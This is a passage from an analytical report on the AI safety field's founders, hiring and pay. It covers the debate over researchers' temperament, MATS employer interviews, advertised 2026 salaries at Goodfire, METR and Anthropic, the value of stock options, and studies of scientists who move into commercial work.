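The doctoral survey gives some support to parts of Kidd's claim. Would-be founders tolerated more risk than other students and were less drawn to basic research than joiners were. But the difference in risk tolerance was modest, and nobody has shown that people who worry about AI are unusually risk-averse.

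Exceptions to the pattern are easy to find, such as Goodfire's Eric Ho, a repeat founder who worries about an AI catastrophe. A founder of Andon Labs, which tests AI models, describes in an essay being fascinated by startups long before starting the company. The founder urges technical people who care about AI safety to start companies instead of joining large labs, arguing that startups are more fun and that the work they do there is less likely to happen without them.

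Such cases can't settle the question, because Kidd is describing a tendency. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 technical people are very worried about AI, and 100 would like to found a company. If the two traits were unrelated, about ten people would have both. If Kidd is right, there might be only five. Either way, a journalist could interview five worried founders and conclude that the traits don't conflict.

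The best available figure is Kidd's estimate, in the discussion below the essay, that about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something. The programme did little to encourage them beyond a short talk to each cohort. The estimate is close to the 11% of doctoral students who merely expected to found a company, so MATS alumni don't seem unusually reluctant. The comparison is rough, since "something" can include a nonprofit and MATS may attract ambitious people. Kidd thinks most of these founders were already interested, which fits the survey's finding that encouragement alone creates few founders.

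### Status and pay

Shlegeris partly agreed with Kidd about status, replying that social pressures in the AI safety community distort his motivations and that he is more motivated to do original intellectual work than would be best for Redwood. He thought Kidd probably felt the problem more than other executives, because the community undervalues work that helps other people do research. Another commenter, who also builds organisations, knew several competent people who had left the field, partly because it gave researchers more respect.

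Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, disagreed. He thought founding an organisation was already fairly high status, at least for people who seem to have some momentum.

Both accounts could be accurate. A founder with $10 million and a team of respected researchers probably gets plenty of admiration, but someone who left a research job six months ago and has no funding may not. People decide whether to become founders while they are still unfunded, so if they care about status, how the community treats beginners matters more to them than how it treats the founder of Goodfire.

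How easily funders can attract founders also depends on whether incentives or temperament do more to keep people away. A good salary and public recognition could persuade capable people who choose research because it pays better and earns more respect, but would do much less to persuade those who dislike selling and managing.

### Whether founders need a research record

Several people who replied to Kidd thought the field needed better founders more than it needed more of them. Oliver Habryka of the online forum LessWrong argued that the best organisations came from people who wrote a great deal and developed their own understanding of the field's problems. He admitted that even this was not a great predictor of success.

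Habryka's main reason is that the market doesn't show AI safety founders when they are wrong. If a company's accounting software isn't useful, its customers leave and the founders learn of their mistake. A company that sells a safety test can keep its customers even if the test misses the most dangerous behaviour, because the customers may not be able to tell. Its founders need enough judgement to notice the problem themselves, so Habryka would like potential founders to publish their thinking or spend a substantial period working under someone who does.

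Habryka also worried about the field encouraging young people to start companies without that preparation. He expected many of them to build AI training tasks that sounded relevant to safety and sell them to large labs. Such tasks could simply make models more capable. Kidd replied that only two companies of roughly this kind had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted it. Habryka answered that selling these tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within two years.

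Neel Nanda likewise recommended getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation. A junior researcher can usually ask a mentor which experiment to run next, but a founder has to make these decisions constantly and may never get clear feedback on them. He thought most attempts to found interpretability organisations were likely to fail, though he was happy for people without much safety expertise to start something with a co-founder who had it.

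Kidd accepted much of this for research organisations and thought strong researchers should usually lead them. But Kidd thought people could learn to found an organisation by doing it, and that advocacy, training and product companies might not need a researcher in charge. Kidd also pointed out that Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, but had since become one of the field's most influential mentors.

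The companies described earlier don't resolve this disagreement. Most had a published safety researcher on the founding team, as Habryka and Nanda would hope, but nobody has measured how much any of the companies has reduced the risks from AI. Pairing researchers with an experienced founder, as Goodfire and SafeWorld did, is a possible compromise. Whether that works depends partly on who has the final say when research and business goals conflict.

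### Whether there are enough ideas to fund

Nina Panickssery, who has also published as Nina Rimsky, raised a different objection. She thought it was very hard to think of AI safety ideas that venture capital would fund, and that people who tried might come up with plans that sounded good to investors but did nothing for safety. Kidd had suggested that startups could find useful new directions in interpretability by trying many ideas, even if most failed. When pressed, Kidd gave Goodfire as an example of a good for-profit company and Softmax as one that was probably not.

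Panickssery's point may explain some of the shortage of founders even if researchers have the temperament to start companies. Suppose 50 researchers would all enjoy running a company, but only five have an idea that could repay a venture fund. The other 45 may sensibly stay where they are because they understand how investors think. Someone who only counted the founders would wrongly conclude that safety researchers dislike business.

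Another commenter doubted that applying to incubators and pitching to investors would lead founders to the most neglected problems, because asking everyone for feedback is a poor way to find a problem that everyone has overlooked. Kidd disagreed, saying that discussing plans can reveal overlooked problems and that many people in the field have lists of projects they wish somebody would start. Kidd also saw room for more companies that test AI models, because there were only three or four sizable ones.

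Joining an existing organisation is still the sensible choice for many people. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an earlier argument for founding more, says that people should normally join an organisation, find a mentor and help it grow, but that the state of the field justified an exception. The many young scientists who join existing organisations may therefore do so out of good judgement as well as a lack of interest in management.

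### Should safety founders avoid risk?

Kidd sees risk aversion as holding the field back, but a commenter called Cleo argued that founders of AI safety organisations should be risk-averse.

An investor can profit from bold founders even if most of them fail, because the loss on each company is limited to the money invested. Cleo argued that an AI safety organisation can do as much harm as good, and the investor doesn't count most of the harm.

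Suppose an investor with $1 million must choose between two founders. The cautious founder plans to sell a testing service to hospitals. The bold founder plans to release a powerful tool that finds weaknesses in AI models, though criminals might also use the tool. The figures below are invented, and "others" means everyone except the investor.

| | Cautious founder | Bold founder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 10% |
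| Value of the investor's shares after success | $3 million | $40 million |
| Benefit to others after success | $4 million | $40 million |
| Chance that the company fails and causes serious harm | 0% | 5% |
| Cost of that harm to others | None | $200 million |
| Investor's expected profit | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| Expected effect on others | $2 million gain | $6 million loss |
| Combined expected effect | $2.5 million gain | $3 million loss |

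The investor expects to receive 10% of $40 million, or $4 million, from the bold founder. That leaves an expected profit of $3 million, six times the expected profit from the cautious founder. If criminals use the tool to cause $200 million of damage, the investor still loses only $1 million, because shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's debts. Other people bear the rest, and for them the expected loss of $10 million outweighs the expected benefit of $4 million.

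Spreading money across many companies protects the investor but not the public. A fund that backed 30 bold founders could expect a profit of $90 million and would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. It would also have about a 79% chance of at least one disaster, assuming the companies' outcomes were independent. On average, 1.5 of the companies would cause serious harm, at a total cost of $300 million.

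The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can act alone. Suppose ten teams could each build the same tool, and nine decide against it because they think it would help criminals more than defenders. The tenth may still release it because it is too optimistic. The team that acts is likely to be one that has underestimated the danger, and its confidence may appeal to investors.

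However, the $1,000 question in the doctoral survey measures willingness to gamble with one's own money, while Cleo's argument concerns willingness to gamble with other people's safety. Someone might happily give up a secure salary to start a company, then delay its product for a year because a test looked worrying. That person would suit both the investor and the public, at least until the company began to run out of money. No study appears to have measured whether safety founders who are cautious with their own money are also cautious with other people's safety.

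### How much harm a safety startup can do

Kidd replied that most AI safety startups would struggle to do significant harm, especially enough to outweigh their expected benefits, because so much of the economy is already devoted to making AI more capable. Kidd made exceptions for a new company building frontier AI models and an advocacy group that damaged the field's reputation, and was unsure about companies that sell training tasks to labs.

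The argument in the example above depends on the 5% chance of serious harm. If the chance were 1%, the expected cost to others would fall from $10 million to $2 million. The bold founder would then produce a combined gain of $5 million, twice that of the cautious one, and the investor's choice would be best for everyone. The two founders produce equal combined gains when the chance is 2.25%.

Kidd's reply is convincing for many of the companies described so far. If SafeWorld's simulator fails to predict an accident, people could be hurt, but its customers can also run physical tests, and the damage would probably be limited. The reply is less reassuring for a company whose approval persuades a lab to release a dangerous model, because the worst result then depends on what the model can do, however small the company is.

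Most safety startups may be unable to do much damage, but Safe Superintelligence, which falls under Kidd's first exception, might. It has raised more than the other twelve companies' listed funding rounds combined.

Good intentions don't guarantee a good result either. Another commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, recruit people through workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who had shown little interest in AI safety, then left an unrelated job a few months later to make OpenAI's models more capable. This example is about recruitment rather than starting a company, and the commenter thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm overall. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni were working to make models more capable at leading labs.

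### Evidence that could test the temperament claim

A good test would be to ask applicants to several training programmes, before they choose their careers, how worried they are about AI, how they feel about risk, and how much they enjoy theory, management and commercial work. Researchers would then follow all the applicants for several years, including those rejected, and record who started a company, who looked for investment and who received it. If Kidd is right, the most worried applicants should be less likely to start companies than equally skilled applicants who worry less, and differences in risk tolerance and interest in theory should explain much of the gap.

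If 10% of the less worried group and 5% of the more worried group became founders, such a study would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The total of 870 is more than the whole technical AI safety workforce counted in 2025. Applicants to training programmes are a larger pool, but one programme might still have to combine several years of data.

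Nobody appears to have published a study like this. Roach and Sauermann asked students the right kinds of questions about preferences and, according to ESMT Berlin, have also studied how those students moved into the job market, but their original survey did not cover concern about AI. MATS knows roughly how many of its alumni became founders but has not published a comparison of their attitudes to risk with those of other alumni. Kidd says Catalyze Impact has received many applications from researchers, which suggests plenty are at least curious about founding something.

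A funder could test whether temperament or incentives keep researchers from starting safety companies. It could choose 200 researchers with a plausible idea for a company and offer half of them, picked at random, a year's research salary to pursue it, with their old jobs held open. If 30 of those 100 started a company, compared with 10 of the others, pay and job security would be holding many people back. If the numbers were 12 and 10, the funder would have reason to look for a different kind of person, or to pair the researchers with someone who enjoys selling.

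## Hiring and pay at safety startups, nonprofits and AI labs

Most people who work on AI safety are employees, so the research that gets done depends heavily on whom organisations hire and what they pay. The evidence on hiring comes mainly from two rounds of interviews by MATS. There are good studies of pay among scientists and startup employees in general, but the only evidence on pay from AI safety is scattered job postings.

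### Demand for people who run experiments

In winter and spring 2024, MATS held 31 interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. Most employers wanted Iterators, who run experiments within an existing agenda, or Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Few wanted Connectors, who create new agendas, though most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record.

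| Employer or funder | Most wanted in 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI labs | Iterators, then Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers | The founder already has the main idea |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators | The team has outgrown its founders' capacity to manage it |
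| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then Connectors | A preference for a few promising directions over many speculative ones |

Many interviewees wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Connectors would therefore make up only 2% or 3% of the new staff.

Small organisations have a practical reason for this. A Connector often starts one to pursue a particular idea, such as a new way to detect deception. The founder then needs four or five people to test the idea on different models. A recruit with a rival idea would divert the team from that work.

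The answers may still understate how useful Connectors are. One reader compared MATS's question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector with a new agenda might do the most good by starting an organisation, and no current employer would advertise that job.

Venture funding can't be the only cause of the preference for experimenters. Many of the small organisations depend on grants, and the funders of independent researchers were making donations. These funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within established lines of research. University researchers also mainly wanted Iterators, although they valued Connectors more than the labs and small organisations did. MATS grouped employers by type and size instead of by source of money, so its results can't show whether investors strengthen the preference.

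The preference also affects who gets trained. After the 2024 interviews, MATS decided to favour Iterators when choosing trainees, partly because they are easier to recognise. A programme can compare two Iterators by their published experiments or by how fast they finish a coding test. Interviewees thought identifying a good Connector usually took weeks of conversation with several experts.

More aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS at the time than employers seemed to want, so a lack of interest doesn't explain why so few get hired. The quality of applicants might, since one interviewee complained that many people had big ideas but few had good ones.

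### Why references matter so much

MATS Research carried out its second round of interviews in late 2025, holding 23 with people from labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, funders and governments. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but they were especially short of senior researchers who could supervise others. If each senior researcher can supervise three juniors well, an organisation with two senior researchers has room for six juniors, however much money it raises.

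Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and a bad hire takes up time they can't spare. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Interviewees found these more informative than credentials, job interviews or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant.

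Competition makes a good reference even more valuable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of material on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about three times the estimated 730 people who work in technical safety. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

A fellowship gives someone a few months to impress a mentor whom employers trust. People who don't get a place have a harder time getting hired, much as founders who know no investors have a harder time raising money. A theorist working alone in a distant city may have written excellent essays but have no colleague who can describe working with them.

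Employers disagree about how long they need to judge someone. Some told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would allow them to assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, may give candidates take-home tests and an in-person trial of about two days, according to its *Careers* page. It usually pays them for both.

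MATS Research found that AI labs separate safety research from the work of building safety measures into products. Labs mostly choose their own engineers for product work, because a change that makes a model less harmful must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have specific expertise such as testing language models.

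Researchers are in short supply, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organisations also struggle to find experienced operations staff, who handle work such as recruitment, contracts and payroll. Many of these vacancies seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Research fellowships rarely admit people without research skills, so personal contacts may be a generalist's most promising way into the field.

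### Whether AI will make new ideas more valuable

Most technical organisations in the second round expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the daily experimental work. An Iterator might now spend a month running one test on twenty models. If AI agents could do this in two days, the team would soon run out of tests and need someone to think of better ones.

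Interviewees also expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools because they could spot and fix badly designed code. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it.

John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, added that labs still wanted Iterators, but ones with excellent "research taste", meaning good judgement about which questions to pursue. This preference could help a theorist who can also design experiments, but it would be less help to someone who works only with arguments and mathematics, because most of the people MATS calls Connectors can also run experiments.

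These forecasts are uncertain. In 2024, interviewees didn't consistently agree about future hiring, and Teichman said nobody at MATS had formally checked how well the first report held up. The second report also summarizes impressions without counting how many people held each view.

Job postings from 2026 show that experimental skills are still in demand. According to its *Member of Technical Staff* posting, METR was mainly hiring people to run its tests of AI models, and wanted skills in research execution and software engineering more than in research science. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) asks for people who want to build and run machine learning experiments.

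Of the three employers with comparable postings, Goodfire, the venture-backed startup, leaves the most room for new ideas. Its *Research Scientist* role includes original research on how AI models work, "high-upside bets on novel techniques", and work on tools for customers. The techniques have to work on real models, so the job wouldn't suit a pure theorist. But these postings give no sign that a company with investors must define research more narrowly than a nonprofit does.

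### How an investor's name attracts applicants

Investors influence hiring even when they take no part in it. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analyses an experiment with job seekers on AngelList Talent, a website for startup jobs. In a similar earlier study, Shai Bernstein had tested how investors respond to information about founders.

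Between February and April 2020, AngelList added badges to some of its search results. One badge marked startups backed by any of 23 leading venture firms, according to NBER's *Track Record of Startups’ Investors Draws Potential Workers* (2022). This badge named a famous company the firm had also backed, as in "Same Investor as Amazon". A second badge marked startups that had raised money in the past six months.

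Each job seeker had a 50% chance of being able to see each badge. The economists could therefore compare how people responded to the same startup with and without the badge. Their sample covered 8,187 job seekers and about 17,000 startups.

The top-investor badge raised the rate of applications by 67%. A startup with a top investor would have received roughly 43 applications per 10,000 appearances in search results without the badge and 72 with it. The badge for recent funding had no detectable effect, so a colourful label alone wasn't enough to attract people. Applicants apparently cared more about who had invested than about how recently the startup had raised money.

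The investor's name mattered most for young startups, which applicants knew little else about, and for job seekers in the San Francisco Bay Area, New York and Boston. Strong and weak candidates responded to the name about equally, so a startup with a famous investor could choose from more applicants, but their overall quality was similar to what it would otherwise have been.

AngelList couldn't see who was eventually hired, so the experiment measures interest rather than hiring. The COVID-19 pandemic also began partway through the experiment, but the results were similar before the United States declared an emergency.

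If safety researchers respond in the same way, an investor's decision affects a startup's hiring as well as its funding. When a leading fund backs only one of two equally good teams, that team gets the money and may also get many more applicants. Both make the team more likely to succeed, which makes the fund's choice look wise.

Safety researchers may be less impressed, because an early investment in Amazon is poor evidence that a fund can tell which work makes AI safer. But Goodfire's job posting lists Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Anthropic among the company's investors, so Goodfire presumably expects applicants to care. There appears to be no comparable experiment on AI safety jobs.

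### What scientists give up to work at a startup

Roach and Sauermann surveyed doctoral students about their interest in founding or joining startups. Their follow-up study, *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?* (2022), covers 2,394 of those students who took research and development jobs in American industry between 2010 and 2016. About 12% joined an early-stage startup, defined as a company no more than five years old with 50 or fewer employees.

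Startup employees earned about 17% less in their first year than similar graduates at established firms, even though startups attracted stronger candidates. Among graduates of the highest-ranked quarter of university departments, 17.8% joined startups, compared with 8.7% from the lowest-ranked quarter.

The best graduates also gave up the most pay by joining startups. Those in the top quarter earned about $24,000 (20.6%) less than their peers at established firms, compared with about $12,000 (12.7%) less for the bottom quarter. Established firms paid more to graduates of better departments, but startups mostly didn't.

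Department rank is a crude measure of ability because it gives every student in a department the same score. Many top departments are also in Boston or near San Francisco, where startups are common. Roach and Sauermann tried a second measure based on publications, patents, awards and pay, and separately controlled for those two regions. Graduates with higher ability were still more likely to join startups.

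Graduates' preferences strongly influenced who applied to startups. Of those who had wanted to join a startup without founding one, 58% applied to at least one, compared with 40% of those who had preferred established firms. Ability made no clear difference to who applied, but startups picked the strongest applicants when making offers.

Many of these graduates seem to have accepted lower pay for a job they liked better. Startup employees reported more freedom to choose their projects and were more likely to say their work was at the cutting edge. Among people with offers from both startups and established firms, those who chose an established firm had more than five times the odds of naming pay as a very important reason, and the same was true of job security.

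Among those who answered a later survey at least five years into their careers, people who had started at a startup were still earning 14.7% less.

Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) found a similar trade-off among biologists between higher wages and the freedom to choose their own questions and publish the answers.

Comparing different researchers' salaries can hide how much pay they would give up to publish. Suppose a strong biologist can earn $100,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $90,000 at one that allows it, while a weaker biologist's offers are $80,000 and $72,000. Either would earn 10% less in the job that allows publishing. But if the strong biologist takes the $90,000 job and the weaker one takes the $80,000 job, publishing will seem to go with higher pay.

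Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received, using only those who had several. Jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even when Stern left out university jobs. As the example would suggest, the pattern depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

Together these studies suggest that a safety startup or nonprofit could compete for researchers by offering interesting problems and the right to publish. Neither study covers people who accept lower pay because they want to prevent a catastrophe, and both predate the recent competition for AI researchers. Roach and Sauermann also warn that well-funded, later-stage startups may pay much better than the small ones they studied.

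### Advertised salaries in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a systematic survey of pay in AI safety. American nonprofits have to disclose in their tax filings what their highest-paid staff earn, but private startups don't, so job postings are the easiest way to compare pay at the two. Postings give the range an employer expects to pay, not what people receive.

The table compares Goodfire, METR and Anthropic. It uses the postings already mentioned, plus Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* (2026) and METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Dates are for the posting or its latest known copy.

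| Employer | Post | Annual salary | Equity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire (startup) | Research Scientist | $200,000–400,000 | Yes | June 2026 |
| Goodfire (startup) | Research Lead, Training | $400,000–600,000 | Yes | July 2026 |
| METR (nonprofit) | Member of Technical Staff | $286,000–503,000 | No | August 2026 |
| METR (nonprofit) | Member of Technical Staff, Research | $250,000–450,000 | No | March 2026 |
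| Anthropic (AI lab) | Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science | $350,000–500,000 | Yes | March 2026 |

The midpoint of the pay range is $300,000 for Goodfire's research scientists, about $395,000 for METR's general technical post and $425,000 for Anthropic's. Goodfire's midpoint is 29% below Anthropic's, a larger gap than Roach and Sauermann found, but the ranges may cover people with different amounts of experience. Goodfire asks for at least two years of experience.

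METR, the nonprofit, advertises higher salaries than the startup. It says its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs, and it may have to pay more in cash because it has no shares to offer. In 2024, METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. By March 2026, the bottom of that range had risen by 58% and the top by 23%. METR was open to paying exceptional researchers far more than the advertised maximum.

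Goodfire and METR don't represent all safety startups and nonprofits. Goodfire has raised more than $200 million, and a startup with $2 million couldn't pay the same salaries. Smaller nonprofits may not be able to match METR's pay either.

At Goodfire, work with customers doesn't seem to pay better than research. The company advertises its *Forward Deployed Research Scientist, Life Sciences* role at $220,000 to $315,000, and the midpoint of that range is about $32,000 below the midpoint for its ordinary research post. Goodfire pays much more for a research lead, who must already have led model training or closely related work in a frontier AI setting. Few people have that experience, and those who do can probably get very good offers from labs.

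The type of work may matter as much as the employer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that technical jobs typically pay better than fieldbuilding, which includes running training programmes and advising donors. This gives student organisers with a computer science degree another reason to become researchers.

All these jobs are in the Bay Area, though Goodfire would also hire a research lead in New York. Goodfire's staff work in the office five days a week, except for one remote week a month. METR expects its technical staff to work in Berkeley three to five days a week.

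A foreign researcher may find it easier to join a nonprofit than a company. The H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, has an annual limit that applies to most companies but not to some nonprofits. METR tells applicants that it can probably sponsor an H-1B outside the limit. Roach and Sauermann found that foreign graduates who needed a visa were less likely than others to work at a startup.

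### What stock options are worth

Salary figures don't include equity, which could make up for a startup's lower pay. Suppose a startup grants a new researcher options on 0.5% of its shares, which the researcher earns over four years. Later funding rounds shrink the stake to 0.3%. The company has a 20% chance of selling for $500 million and is otherwise worth nothing.

If the sale happens, the stake is worth 0.3% of $500 million, or $1.5 million. Its expected value is 20% of that, which is $300,000, or $75,000 for each of the four years.

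The researcher would receive less in practice, because they must buy the shares at their value at the time of the grant. If that was $100,000 for 0.5% of the company, a successful sale would leave them with $1.4 million, and the expected value would fall to $280,000.

Investors also usually have the right to take back what they invested or take their share of the sale price, whichever is worth more. If they had put in $100 million and the company sold for only $90 million, they would take all of it and the researcher would get nothing. Some investors negotiate the right to recover their money first and then also share in the rest. In the $500 million sale, that would leave $400 million to divide, and the researcher's 0.3% would be worth $1.2 million. After the $100,000 purchase cost, the grant's expected value would be $220,000, or $55,000 a year.

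Leaving early can be expensive too, because many startups give departing employees only about three months to buy their shares. A researcher who leaves after four years would have to pay $100,000 for shares that will probably be worthless, or give them up.

The Anthropic midpoint is $125,000 a year above the Goodfire midpoint, so a researcher who took the lower salary would give up $500,000 over four years. Even before these deductions, the startup would need a 33% chance of the $500 million sale for its equity to make up the difference. Labs offer equity too, and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an Anthropic posting copied by GrabJobs, mentions matching for staff who donate theirs. Anthropic's shares now have a market price, so its employees have a much better idea of what their equity is worth.

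Few employees seem to choose startups for the stock options. In a survey of Americans with science and engineering degrees that Roach and Sauermann cite, only 10% saw startup equity mainly as pay, while 30% compared it to a lottery ticket. In their own study, about three-quarters of startup employees received options, but they earned no less than those who received none. When asked why able people accept lower pay at startups, Roach said "it’s likely not because of stock options", according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Top scientists, engineers choose startups over tech behemoths*.

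### Who can afford the gamble

The company in the example would just meet the rule for a venture fund's investments, because a 20% chance of $500 million is worth $100 million. A fund that bought shares in thirty such companies would almost certainly have at least one success, but an employee works at only one and has an 80% chance of getting nothing.

How much that matters depends on the employee's savings. Economists often assume that doubling a person's wealth is worth the same to them whether they start rich or poor. On that assumption, someone with wealth *W* would value a 20% chance of $1.5 million as much as a certain payment *c*, where

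*W* + *c* = *W*^0.8 × (*W* + $1.5 million)^0.2

For someone with $100,000 in savings, *c* is about $74,000, or $18,500 a year over four years. For someone with $2 million, it is about $237,000, or $59,000 a year. If the startup paid $50,000 a year less than another employer, the richer person should take the job and the poorer one should refuse it, even if both would enjoy the work equally.

Personal circumstances also affect who can take a startup job. Someone with children and a mortgage in San Francisco may not be able to live on the lower salary while waiting for a sale. A foreign employee whose visa depends on the job might have to leave the country if the company fails.

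Employees who plan to donate the proceeds of their stock options have a reason to value the options at nearly their full expected value. They don't need the money to live on, and one person's donation is small compared with everything else donors give. The chance to make a large donation might therefore attract altruistic researchers to a startup even if they are cautious with their own savings.

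Attitudes to risk had a modest effect among the graduates Roach and Sauermann followed. Those clearly more willing to take risks were about 15% more likely than average to join a startup. Nobody appears to have published similar data for AI safety, or any figures on the savings of people who join safety startups.

Former lab employees are probably in the best position to risk joining a startup. A researcher who has sold $2 million of Anthropic shares could spend four years at one and still be comfortable if it failed. A new graduate with the same skills and $100,000 in savings might sensibly prefer a salary at METR.

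## What commercial work has done to researchers in other sciences

When a theorist joins a startup and stops writing theory, it is hard to tell whether the startup's incentives changed their work or they joined because they already wanted to do something else. Economists have studied the same problem by comparing thousands of careers among biomedical scientists and AI researchers. Scientists who stayed at universities and patented their work moved only slightly towards commercial topics, while those who left for companies published much less.

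### Life scientists who patent

When a company pays to use a university's patent, the scientist who made the invention typically receives about 40% of the money. This gives university scientists a financial reason to choose patentable topics.

Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, followed 3,862 randomly chosen American life scientists between 1968 and 1999. About 12% of them patented something, and these scientists differed from the rest before they patented. Scientists whose research most resembled the work of earlier patenters were about 40% more likely to apply for a first patent, and applications often followed an especially productive year.

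Simply comparing patenters with everyone else would therefore be misleading. Suppose 50 of 100 drug researchers patent, but only 10 of 100 evolution researchers do. Suppose also that patenting doesn't change anyone's work, and that 40% of each drug researcher's papers have commercial uses, compared with 10% of each evolution researcher's. The 60 patenters would still average 35%, compared with 21% for the other 140, only because a larger share of the patenters study drugs.

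Azoulay and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to people who made an unlikely choice. A drug researcher had a 50% chance of patenting, so each one who did counts as two people. An evolution researcher had a 10% chance, so each one who did counts as ten. After weighting, the patenters represent 100 drug researchers and 100 evolution researchers, and so do the non-patenters. Both groups average 25%, and the false effect disappears. If a gap remained, patenting itself would be a likely cause.

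The economists estimated each scientist's chance of patenting each year from their publications, topics, employer and past work with companies, and used those estimates to weight the comparison. Scientists who had started to patent published about 27% more papers than similar scientists who had not. Without the weighting, the gap was 48%, so selection accounted for much of it.

The scientists' topics changed less. Azoulay and colleagues scored each scientist's research by how closely the words in its titles matched those used by earlier patenters, and patenting raised this score by about 9%. It also raised the share of papers written with someone from a company by 29%, which would take the average scientist from 7.5% of papers to about 9.7%. They don't treat this as a loss, because research can be both useful to companies and scientifically important.

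The method's main weakness is that it can only correct for what the records contain. A biologist might decide to do work that is more useful to patients, apply for a patent soon afterwards and take up new topics over the next few years. The decision would have caused both changes, but the data would make it look as if patenting had changed the research. The economists calculated that hidden influences would have to be substantial to overturn their result on the number of papers, but nobody can rule such influences out.

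The study also stopped following scientists once they left academia, so it says little about what happens to people who join companies.

### Biomedical researchers who join small firms

Toole and Czarnitzki (2007), in *Life Scientist Mobility from Academe to Industry*, studied researchers who left academia, at least for a time. They started with about 61,000 life scientists who had received grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They identified those who had founded or joined small firms through a federal programme that pays for such firms' research. The programme requires the lead scientist to spend at least 51% of their time at the firm during the project.

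The economists compared these scientists with randomly chosen NIH-funded peers and with their own earlier records. The entrepreneurs had been more productive than their peers throughout their academic careers, so firms were attracting some of the best researchers. Their academic output then fell significantly after they began working for a firm. Comparing scientists with their own earlier records controls for lasting differences in ability or love of science, but not for a change in motivation around the time of the move.

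Toole and Czarnitzki estimate that academia loses about 26% of a scientist's yearly papers with each departure. They assume that the scientist leaves for good and that the university immediately hires an average NIH-funded scientist instead. The loss is the difference between what the two would publish, so it measures how productive the departing scientists are compared with that average. If only average scientists joined firms, the estimated loss would be zero, even if they all stopped publishing.

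Many academic founders don't leave academia for good. An earlier study that Toole and Czarnitzki cite found that 70% of the academics who founded a sample of biotechnology firms worked there only part-time. In a 2009 follow-up, the two economists grouped scientists by how fully they left academia and whether they returned. According to ZEW, the German research institute that published it, none of the groups regained its earlier publication record. Those who left only partly, or later returned, published about as much as scientists who had never joined a firm, while those who left permanently published less.

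A university post may therefore protect a scientist's research. But scientists choose whether to keep their posts, and those who care most about publishing are probably the most reluctant to leave. Both studies measure how much scientists published and patented, so neither can show whether they changed topics.

### AI researchers who move to industry

Two studies follow researchers in AI and related fields. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses job histories from online professional profiles, and *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) uses employment records from the US Census Bureau.

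Both papers compare people who moved to companies with people who moved to academic jobs. People who change jobs may be ambitious, restless or at the end of a project, so their output might change wherever they went. Comparing them with other movers, rather than with people who stayed in their jobs, removes some of that effect.

| | Miserocchi and colleagues | Akcigit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
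| Researchers tracked | About 150,000 in computer science, worldwide | 42,000 in AI, in the United States |
| Where they moved | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft | Any employer outside higher education |
| Compared with | People who moved to tenure-track university posts | People who moved between academic jobs |
| Papers per year | 57% fewer after five years | About 65% fewer after three years |
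| Other results | 46% fewer AI papers, 65% fewer in other areas | 530% more patents, 63% higher earnings |

These falls are much larger than anything in the biomedical studies. Most of the moves also seem to last, since about 70% of the academics Akcigit and colleagues tracked into industry were still there five years later.

Miserocchi and colleagues provide the best evidence on how commercial work changes the topics researchers study. After joining the six firms, people cut their AI papers less than their other work. They became more likely to write highly cited papers in AI and less likely to do so in other areas of computer science. Within AI, publications fell least in language processing, where the firms had far more data and computing power than universities. Publications fell sharply in areas such as robotics, security and human-computer interaction.

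Researchers who publish less on a subject may still be working on it. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that firms may be keeping research secret, as well as steering people towards subjects where the firms have an advantage. The jump in patents fits the first explanation. A theorist at a company might likewise continue the same research without publishing it, and other theorists would still not see the results.

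The economists suspect that companies will neglect research with distant or uncertain profits, including theory that explains how opaque AI models work. They haven't tested this yet.

Both studies assume that the two groups' output would have followed parallel paths if nobody had moved. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign of different trends before people moved. In the other study, publications by people who later joined big technology firms had been rising faster than those of future professors. The study exaggerates the later fall if these people were rushing out papers to attract job offers, but understates it if their output would have kept rising faster.

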